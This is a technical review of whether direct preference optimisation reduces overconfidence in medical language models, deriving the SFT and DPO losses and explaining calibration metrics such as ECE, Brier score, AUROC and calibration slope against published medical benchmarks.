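# Direct preference optimisation for reducing overconfident predictions in domain-specific medical models

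## Overconfident medical models, supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. Developers of medical models usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce reference answers. Both steps change the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers, so they can change both its confidence and its accuracy. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer being correct. A model is overconfident when the answers it gives at a certain confidence are correct less often than that probability. Whether DPO reduces overconfidence in medical models depends on what the pairs contain and on what the training loss rewards.

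Overconfidence can make a wrong diagnosis more dangerous. In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. From his notes, a model gives a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, with 95% confidence. He actually has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Doctors treat clots with anticoagulants, which can worsen the bleeding from a tear. A doctor who trusts the 95% figure may start an anticoagulant before a scan has ruled out other causes. If the model had given 55% instead, most doctors would want the scan first, because the probability of another diagnosis would be almost half.

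A model is overconfident when its diagnoses are right less often than its stated confidence implies, so one confident error is not enough to show overconfidence. If a model assigns 95% confidence to each of a hundred diagnoses and 95 are right, its confidence is accurate, even though five patients receive a wrong answer. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident, and the doctor cannot tell this from the 95% figure.

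Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against contrary evidence, make harm from overconfident models plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy below the unaided level. However, Dratsch and colleagues varied whether the suggestions were right, not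 how sure they sounded. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that assured language makes clinicians more compliant, but found no studies that had tested this directly.

### Domain-specific medical models

A domain-specific medical model is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, trained further on medical text, images or cases. Such training differs from giving a general model medical instructions. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decoding large language models for radiology* that fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, while prompting does not.

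A current example is Google's MedGemma, which Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. They started from Gemma 3, a general model, in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. For the versions that take images, they first retrained the image-reading component on millions of medical image–text pairs, mixed into general data at a weight of 2% to preserve its general ability. They then continued training the language model on a mixture in which medical images made up about 12%. For text, they had a larger "teacher" model answer the training questions from several medical datasets and about 200,000 synthetic questions, then trained MedGemma on its answers and probabilities. These datasets include MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions used throughout this field.

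In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested seven general-purpose and four medical models on seven tasks that probe for hallucination, which they define as misleading medical content. The medical models did worse, with a median share of hallucination-free answers of 51.3%, compared with 76.6% for the general-purpose models.

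The first version of the paper, from March 2025, tested models on Med-HALT, a benchmark with three tests of reasoning and four of memory. In the False Confidence Test, the model receives a randomly chosen answer to a medical question, presented as correct, and has to judge whether it is right. Another reasoning test offers only wrong options, so the right response is "none of the above", and a third consists of nonsensical questions that the model should recognise as such. The memory tests ask for the titles or links of research articles. Models gained one point for each right answer and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. The general models in that version included OpenAI's o1-preview, o3-mini and GPT-4o, several of Google's Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. The medical models were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B. The November 2025 revision, which reports the two medians,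 includes Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedGemma.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of medical training, because all three medical models in the March version descend from LLaMA, an early open model, while the general group included some of the strongest systems of the time. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports the same two medians and adds that ordinary accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, at 88.7% for medical models and 85.2% for general ones. If so, a difference in general ability would not explain the gap. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning on narrow clinical text gives a model strong priors about what a medical answer looks like, whereas broader training preserves better-calibrated uncertainty. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the medians cannot confirm it because a hallucination rate counts bad answers without measuring the model's confidence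 in them.

Comparing a medical model with the model it was built from is cleaner, and this comparison favours the medical model. On the hard portion of MedHallu, a benchmark in which models must tell correct medical answers from plausible false ones, Sellergren and colleagues report a score of 0.50 for the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma and 0.09 for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. Physicians found inaccuracies in 15.4% of MedGemma's answers to open-ended questions and 18.5% of Gemma 3's. MedGemma belongs to the weaker group in the study by Kim and colleagues, but it still improves on the model it came from. However, *MedHallu* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that general models could outperform medically fine-tuned ones when the test supplied the relevant knowledge. It also found that precision rose when models could answer "not sure".

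Medical training, then, neither guarantees reliability nor rules it out. Much depends on what the training does to the model's probabilities.

### Token probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (262,000 in MedGemma's case) and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model assigns 0.7 to "pulmonary" and then 0.9 to "embolism", the answer "pulmonary embolism" has a probability of 0.63. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability of each option's letter. A model can also write out a percentage, as in the invented case above, but that percentage may not match its token probabilities.

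SFT works directly on these probabilities. The developer supplies a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y$ made up of $T$ tokens, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the reference answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.3 adds 1.20 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Only a probability of 1 adds nothing. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compare the two training methods in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* and describe SFT as training the model to mimic the reference responses. This matches the formula, which has no term for wrong answers. They lose probability only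 because the probabilities must sum to 1 and the reference answer takes a larger share.

Training with cross-entropy does not inherently make a model overconfident. If a hundred patients in the training data have indistinguishable notes, and 70 have an embolism and 30 a dissection, the average loss is lowest when the model assigns those diagnoses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, matching their frequencies. The problem starts when the dataset is small and the model trains on it many times. The model can then learn to recognise individual patients from details unrelated to their disease, and lower the loss further by raising the probability of each patient's reference answer towards 1. It may be just as confident about a new patient, for whom those details are uninformative.

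### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback in fewer steps. In that procedure, developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

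DPO trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the original procedure, the SFT model writes both answers and people choose between them. Savage and colleagues instead made their clinical reasoning pairs from MedQA, using the correct answer from the exam key as the preferred answer and a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected one.

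To get from pairs to a loss, Rafailov and colleagues assume that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Here $z$ is the difference between two answers' rewards, so the probability that one is preferred to the other depends only on that difference. Two answers with equal rewards are each preferred half of the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred 88% of the time.

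The older procedure looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that normally comes from SFT. The second term measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen, and without a penalty the language model may lose its variety and collapse onto single high-reward answers.

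This maximisation has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to give the reward in terms of the model:

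$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so they share $Z(x)$, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model and asking for the weights that make the observed preferences most probable gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

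The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ is the preferred answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\rho(y_l)$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss falls as $\rho(y_w)$ rises relative to $\rho(y_l)$. The penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer appears as a separate term because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, it is implicit in the ratios' use of that model.

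Each gradient update to the model's parameters raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, scaling both changes by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is large when the model's implied rewards rank $y_l$ above $y_w$ and small when they rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output can degenerate.

### One update on a clinical pair

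In a training example based on the chest pain case, the preferred answer is aortic dissection and the rejected answer is pulmonary embolism. We treat each diagnosis as a single choice with its own score. The SFT model assigns a probability of 0.30 to dissection, 0.60 to embolism and 0.10 to everything else.

At the start the trained model and the reference model are identical. Both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. In this simplified model the gradient raises the score of dissection and lowers that of embolism by equal amounts. Take β = 0.1 and a step large enough to move each score by 0.5 (a real step would be far smaller):

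| Diagnosis | Before | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection (preferred) | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Pulmonary embolism (rejected) | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Everything else | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The log-ratio is now +0.54 for dissection and −0.46 for embolism, a difference of 1.0. Multiplying this by β gives 0.1, and the loss drops to $-\log \sigma(0.1) = 0.644$. The weight on the next update also drops, from 0.50 to 0.475, because the pair is in the right order by a small margin.

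In the same example, the loss gives the preference a probability of 90% when β times the difference in log-ratios reaches 2.2. With β at 0.5, the odds of dissection against embolism must grow 81-fold from their value in the reference model to reach that point. With β at 0.1, they must grow about 3.5 billion-fold. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from the reference model before the training signal fades. Savage and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, kept whichever worked best on a separate development set, and set the length of training by where the validation error levelled off.

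The loss depends only on the relative movement of the two answers. Suppose that training had instead left dissection at 0.20 and embolism at 0.10, with 0.70 on other diagnoses. Dissection, the correct answer, would be less probable than at the start, but embolism would have fallen by more, so the loss would be 0.626, lower than after the update in the table. The formula also doesn't compare a probability with how often the model is right at that probability.

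### Why DPO follows SFT, and why it might curb overconfidence

DPO needs a reference model, and the SFT model is the natural choice. In the original procedure, the SFT model also generated the answers in the preference pairs, so the ratios in the loss are computed on answers it might give. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training on the preferred answers alone, which is itself a form of SFT. Starting with SFT also helps because reference answers directly teach medical vocabulary and the format of a discharge summary, which are hard to learn from comparisons that show only which of two answers is better. Savage and colleagues followed the usual order, selecting the best SFT model for each task and starting DPO from it.

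This second step might curb overconfidence because it uses rejected answers. SFT shows the model only good answers, so the model can learn their confident tone without learning the limits of its own knowledge. DPO also shows it a wrong answer and lowers that answer's probability. If the model currently favours the wrong answer, as it did with embolism in the example, DPO targets the kind of error that does the most harm in a clinic. Savage and colleagues suggest that DPO helps with harder clinical tasks because SFT strengthens simple associations between words, while the contrast between good and bad answers lets the model recognise more complex patterns. A model that distinguishes similar conditions better should make fewer confident mistakes, but they measured the quality of the answers, not the model's confidence in them.

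For DPO to reduce overconfidence, the rejected answers have to resemble the model's own confident errors. A wrong option picked at random from an exam question may be one to which the model already assigned a low probability, and lowering that probability further corrects very little. The correction also has to generalise to patients outside the training set.

A harder problem is that the same update that lowers the probability of the wrong answer ordinarily raises the probability of the right one. In the example, the model went from 0.60 on a wrong diagnosis to 0.52 on a correct one, which is an improvement. More updates on the same pair would push the probability of dissection towards 1. If the next patient has similar notes but has a clot, the model would then wrongly diagnose dissection with high confidence. Overconfidence falls only if DPO raises the share of correct answers by more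 than it raises the model's confidence in them.

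## How the calibration of medical model outputs is measured

To find out whether DPO makes a medical model less overconfident, researchers measure the model's confidence in each answer and how closely those confidences match the share of answers that are right. They have several ways of measuring each, and the same model can be fairly well calibrated by one measure and badly overconfident by another.

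### Token probability, stated confidence and repeated sampling

Reading the token probability of the letter a model chooses on a multiple-choice question takes only one run of the model, but the developer has to provide access to the probabilities. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) excluded the Claude and Gemini models because their developers did not provide this access at the time.

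Stated confidence works with any model, and it is the only kind a doctor sees in an ordinary chat. In *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, Savage, Wang and colleagues let the model answer first, then showed it the question and its answer again and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The form of the request has a large effect. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a general model in situations where it should have expressed uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to pick a number.

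Stated confidence tends to be higher than token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a general benchmark with ten options per question. The models got most of the questions wrong, and their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their mean token probability.

With repeated sampling, the researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and counts how often the answers agree. If 12 of 15 runs give pulmonary embolism, the confidence is 0.8. Savage, Wang and colleagues used 15 runs per question, so this source of confidence takes the most computation of the three.

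All three become less reliable when the model writes a diagnosis in its own words. One diagnosis has many wordings, so the token probability of "pulmonary embolism" leaves out the probability that the model assigns to "PE" or "a clot in the lung". Long medical terms have the opposite effect and make confidence look too high, because once a model has written the start of a term, the remaining tokens are almost certain and raise the average. If the first of four tokens has a probability of 0.3 and the others 0.99, the average is 0.82, although the probability of the whole term is 0.29. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of estimating confidence on 583 cases that called for a free-text diagnosis, and found that specialised medical terms interfere with the token-based methods.

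Repeated sampling avoids the problem of wording if the researcher can recognise answers that mean the same thing. Savage, Wang and colleagues either had GPT-4 count the matching answers or compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning. But sampling cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. Ren and colleagues found that the uneven frequency of diagnoses in medical data makes methods based on agreement between samples less stable. A model that always answers with the common disease will look certain even when the patient has the rare one. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, o1, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were all overconfident on clinical problems designed to defeat habitual reasoning, when confidence was measured by repeated sampling.

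Stated confidence avoids both of those problems, but a single percentage for a long answer can't show that the diagnosis is sound but the treatment plan is doubtful. The percentages also vary little. In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, models mostly gave multiples of 5 above 80, whether or not their answers were right.

None of the three shows that the model has enough information about the patient. A diagnosis can fit a short note and still be wrong because the note omits the deciding symptom. Ren and colleagues therefore gave models between 1% and 100% of each case and checked whether confidence rose along with accuracy. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, similarly distinguish next-word probability from pre-test probability, the chance of a disease that a doctor estimates before ordering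 a test.

Researchers have not agreed on the best way to measure a model's confidence. Savage, Wang and colleagues found that repeated sampling generally separated right from wrong answers best on open-ended cases, while Bentegeac and colleagues found that token probability worked better than stated confidence on exam questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking of stated and token confidence can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same. A comparison of a model before and after DPO should therefore use the same confidence measure, prompt and questions both times.

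### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Suppose a model makes 100 diagnoses. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.65, and 26 of those (65%) are right. Overall, 71 diagnoses are right.

A reliability diagram, or calibration curve, plots the share of correct answers against confidence. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the confidence range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins and plots one point per bin, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts them below it. The example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.65, 0.65), and one well below it, at (0.95, 0.75).

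Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, acc is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf is the bin's mean confidence. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

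The formula uses absolute differences, so ECE is the same for an overconfident model and one that is underconfident by the same amount. Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence shows the direction of the error. In the example this gives 0.83 − 0.71 = +0.12, so the whole error is overconfidence.

Adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses the same average as expected calibration error but sets the bin boundaries so that each bin holds about the same number of predictions. This helps with medical models because their confidences are mostly close to 1, which leaves most equal-width bins almost empty. Bentegeac and colleagues treat an ACE above 0.25 as poor calibration.

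Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin, 0.20 in the example. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) used it to compare MedGemma-27B with Gemma-3-27B, a general model of the same family and size, on multiple-choice questions about patient records. Accuracy was similar, but MCE was 0.707 for the medical model and 0.277 for the general one. This suggests that medical training can damage calibration without affecting accuracy, but the evidence is weak on its own because the worst bin may contain only a few answers.

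### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A correct diagnosis at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. At 0.65, a correct diagnosis adds 0.1225 and a wrong one adds 0.4225. The sum over all 100 diagnoses is 22.75, so the Brier score is 0.2275. The 15 wrong diagnoses at 0.95 contribute about 60% of the total.

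Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, describe the Brier score as a proper scoring rule. This means that, on average, a model gets its best score by giving its true chance of being right. Suppose that this chance is $z$ and the model gives a confidence of $c$. The expected squared error is

$$z(1-c)^2 + (1-z)c^2 = (c-z)^2 + z(1-z)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $c$, and the first is smallest when $c = z$, so overconfidence and underconfidence both make the score worse.

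Absolute error looks like a natural alternative, but it is not proper. Its expected value is

$$z(1-c) + (1-z)c = z + c(1-2z)$$

which is a straight line in $c$. When $z$ is above 0.5 the line slopes down, and the lowest error is at $c = 1$. When $z$ is below 0.5 the lowest error is at $c = 0$. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected absolute error of 0.42 if it gives its true confidence of 0.7, and 0.30 if it claims to be certain. Its expected squared errors are 0.21 and 0.30, so the Brier score favours the true figure. A developer who trained or selected models by absolute error would be rewarding overconfidence.

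Log loss, the cross-entropy loss of SFT applied to these confidences, is also proper. It penalises confident errors even more heavily than the Brier score does, because the loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, while the squared error never exceeds 1.

### AUROC of confidence

Besides being calibrated, a model's confidences should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so that a doctor knows which answers to check. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

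The example has 71 right answers and 29 wrong ones, which makes 2,059 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 630 pairs, the right answer has a confidence of 0.95 and the wrong one has a confidence of 0.65. Another 1,039 pairs are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (630 + 519.5) / 2,059, or about 0.56, only slightly better than guessing.

Now compare this model with one that makes the same diagnoses but gives 0.71 every time, and with one that lowers 0.95 to 0.75 and leaves 0.65 alone:

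| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 60 answers, 0.65 for 40 | 0.12 | 0.2275 | 0.56 |
| 0.71 for all 100 | 0 | 0.2059 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 for 60 answers, 0.65 for 40 | 0 | 0.2035 | 0.56 |

The model that always gives 0.71 has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original, but its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. The third row shows what successful post-hoc calibration would produce: less overconfidence and the same AUROC, because the answers keep the same ranking by confidence. DPO could change any of the three metrics and the number of correct diagnoses. A study that reports only one of these doesn't show whether the others changed.

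A model can also be overconfident while giving every answer the same confidence. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a test on medical image questions, Qwen3-VL-32B had a confidence of 1.000 on every question and an accuracy of 0.803. Its ECE was 0.197 and its AUROC was exactly 0.500.

Good separation can be useful even when calibration is poor. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on exam questions and found ECEs between 0.242 and 0.486. The better of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had an AUROC of 0.734 on the English questions when Mariya ranked its answers by the margin between the two most probable options. Keeping only the most confident 20% of those answers cut the error rate from 43.9% to 9.8%. Savage, Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they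 sampled answers repeatedly. Comparing answers by numerical representations of their meaning gave the best separation, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79, but poor calibration. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers gave slightly lower AUROCs, 0.66 to 0.74, and better calibration.

### Calibration slope and intercept

Clinical statisticians often fit a line instead of using bins. They first convert each predicted probability $p$ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then use logistic regression to estimate the observed log-odds from the predicted ones:

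$$\text{observed log-odds} = a + b \times \text{predicted log-odds}$$

Perfect calibration has an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. A negative intercept means the probabilities are too high, at least near 50%. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high probabilities too high and low ones too low.

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) reports both numbers for a system that predicts appendicitis in children. A language model extracts symptoms and test results from a written case, and XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, turns them into a probability. The figures therefore describe the classifier's calibration, not the language model's, but the method would be the same for either. The researchers trained the classifier on 580 patients from a hospital in Regensburg and tested the system on another 202 from the same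 hospital and an external cohort of 301 from Düsseldorf.

In Düsseldorf the intercept was −0.060 and the slope 0.513. On that line, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to an observed risk of about 81%, and a predicted 5% to about 17%, while a prediction of 50% is almost right. Judged by the intercept alone, the model would have seemed well calibrated. A slope this far below 1 on new patients is a common sign of overfitting, which can also occur when SFT repeats a small dataset many times.

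At the original hospital, the calibration slope was close to ideal, at 1.113, but the intercept was −2.936, so the predicted risks were much too high. The system ranked patients there almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982 compared with 0.804 in Düsseldorf, but its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.167 compared with 0.096.

### Baseline overconfidence in medical question answering

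Bentegeac and colleagues provide one of the fullest baselines. They tested nine general models from 2023 and 2024 on US MedQA questions, asking each for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Their calibration and AUROC figures cover 2,487 questions. Brier scores ranged from 0.09 (GPT-4o) to 0.35 (Gemma 2-9b) for token probability, and from 0.10 (GPT-4o) to 0.42 (Phi-3-Mini) for stated confidence. AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability and from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

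Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so these scores need a reference point. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, and a model with the same accuracy and a constant confidence of 89% would score 0.098. GPT-4o's scores are excellent mainly because it made few errors. Phi-3-Mini was right 56.5% of the time, and a constant confidence of 100% would have given it a score of 0.435. Its actual score of 0.42 is only slightly better than that, and much worse than the 0.25 that any model would get with a constant confidence of 50%.

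The token probabilities were also too high, even though they separated right from wrong answers well. The best cut-off was between 91% and 100%, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1-70b it was 99%. Above that, 96% of answers were right, but below it only 59% were, so a doctor who took a token probability of 90% at face value would have trusted the answer too much.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) put 1,965 questions from five specialties to 12 models, including the medically trained Llama OpenBio. They asked each model to give every answer option a percentage, with the percentages adding up to 100. Averaged over the models, stated confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Llama OpenBio was slightly more confident when it was wrong (78.1%) than when it was right (77.7%),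 and its accuracy was 59.2%. Llama-3-70B, a general model of the same family and size, had an accuracy of 63.4% and an average confidence of 57.3%. The medical model was therefore overconfident by almost 19 points, while the general one was underconfident by about 6. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and their training may have differed in more than its medical content.

Li and colleagues found that two medical models, Meditron-7B (2023) and MeLLaMA-13B (2024), were better calibrated than small general models. They tested the models on 3,000 true-or-false statements built from a large database of medical terms and relations, and the medical models' calibration curves were closer to the diagonal. Meditron was still clearly overconfident at confidence levels between 0.4 and 0.8. MeLLaMA followed the diagonal closely above 0.5 but fell below it at lower levels, which Li and colleagues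 call overconfidence.

That label is debatable. Li and colleagues' formula compares the predicted probability with the share of positive cases. If the prediction is the probability that a statement is true, a model favours "false" when it predicts a value below 0.5. In that range, a point below the diagonal would mean that "false" was right more often than the model predicted, so the model was underconfident in its chosen answer. Li and colleagues also didn't test the base models of Meditron and MeLLaMA, so the curves don't isolate the effect of medical training.

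Newer models are more accurate, and some are better calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to rate their confidence in their answers to 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest mean ECE, 0.060, and GPT-4o the highest, 0.127. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident.

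GPT-6 models were overconfident in one medical study and underconfident in another. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's mean probability for its chosen option was 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points above its accuracy on every medical benchmark tested. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered 97.7% of 172 exam questions correctly, but its mean probability was only 92.8% in Spanish and 91.4% in English. The questions were so easy for the model that its mean probability could have exceeded its accuracy by at most 2.3 points.

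*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises this literature and concludes that neither stated confidence nor token probability reveals much about whether a medical answer is right. That is too strong for token probability, for which Bentegeac and colleagues found AUROCs of up to 0.87. *OmniMed-Jev* also says that instruction tuning and preference optimisation raise accuracy but inflate confidence. Baseline studies cannot settle this, because they compare finished models that differ in many ways besides preference training.

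### Limits of ECE

ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Suppose that 50 answers have a confidence of 0.85 and all are right, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.95 and only 40 are right. With bins 0.1 wide, each group falls in its own bin with a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.15. With a single bin from 0.8 to 1, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so ECE is 0. In practice the effect can be much smaller. *Jev in Medicine* reports that other ways of binning changed each model's ECE by at most 0.005.

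Small samples raise ECE even for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, such a model might give 90% confidence to every answer. If 100 of its answers are split at random into five groups of 20, each group will have 18 right answers on average, but chance will typically move the count by about one in either direction. Deviations in both directions add to ECE, so it comes out near 0.05 instead of 0.

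Boie and colleagues compared specialties using 100 questions for each, and mean ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With so few questions, chance alone might explain most of the lower figure but is unlikely to explain most of the higher one. Similarly, a 0.02 drop in ECE after DPO, measured on a few hundred questions, means little unless the researchers also report how much the figure varies when they resample the questions.

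An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 is an average gap between confidence and accuracy, not a count of errors, and it can come entirely from underconfidence. It therefore doesn't imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, although Boie and colleagues suggest it does. Their broader warning that pooled figures can hide risks is sound.

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about a small group of patients. Suppose that a model gives a confidence of 0.90 to each of 1,000 diagnoses and 900 are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But if 50 of the patients have a rare emergency, such as an aortic dissection, and the model is right about only 20 of them, its accuracy is 40% for the patients in the greatest danger and about 93% for the rest. Researchers can find such a problem only by calculating calibration separately for each group,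 which requires enough patients in each.

The average gap between confidence and accuracy also doesn't show how many errors a model makes at high confidence. *Jev in Medicine* compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, which was also overconfident on every benchmark, by 5.8 to 13.6 points. GPT-6 Sol made fewer errors than Jev (237 compared with 346), but it assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to 180 of its wrong answers, compared with 48 for Jev. The number of high-confidence errors matters more than the average gap for a doctor who checks only the doubtful answers.

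### Abstention tests

Researchers can test whether a model declines to answer when it should, instead of asking it for a confidence score. This test measures behaviour and works even when the model's probabilities are unavailable.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) introduced MedAbstain, which has four versions of each exam question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with facts needed for the answer removed, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible answers instead of one, and a larger set means more uncertainty. The method uses questions with known answers to find a probability cut-off such that the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the cut-off is 0.2, a model that assigns 0.60 to embolism, 0.30 to dissection and 0.10 to everything else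 returns a set of two diagnoses, embolism and dissection.

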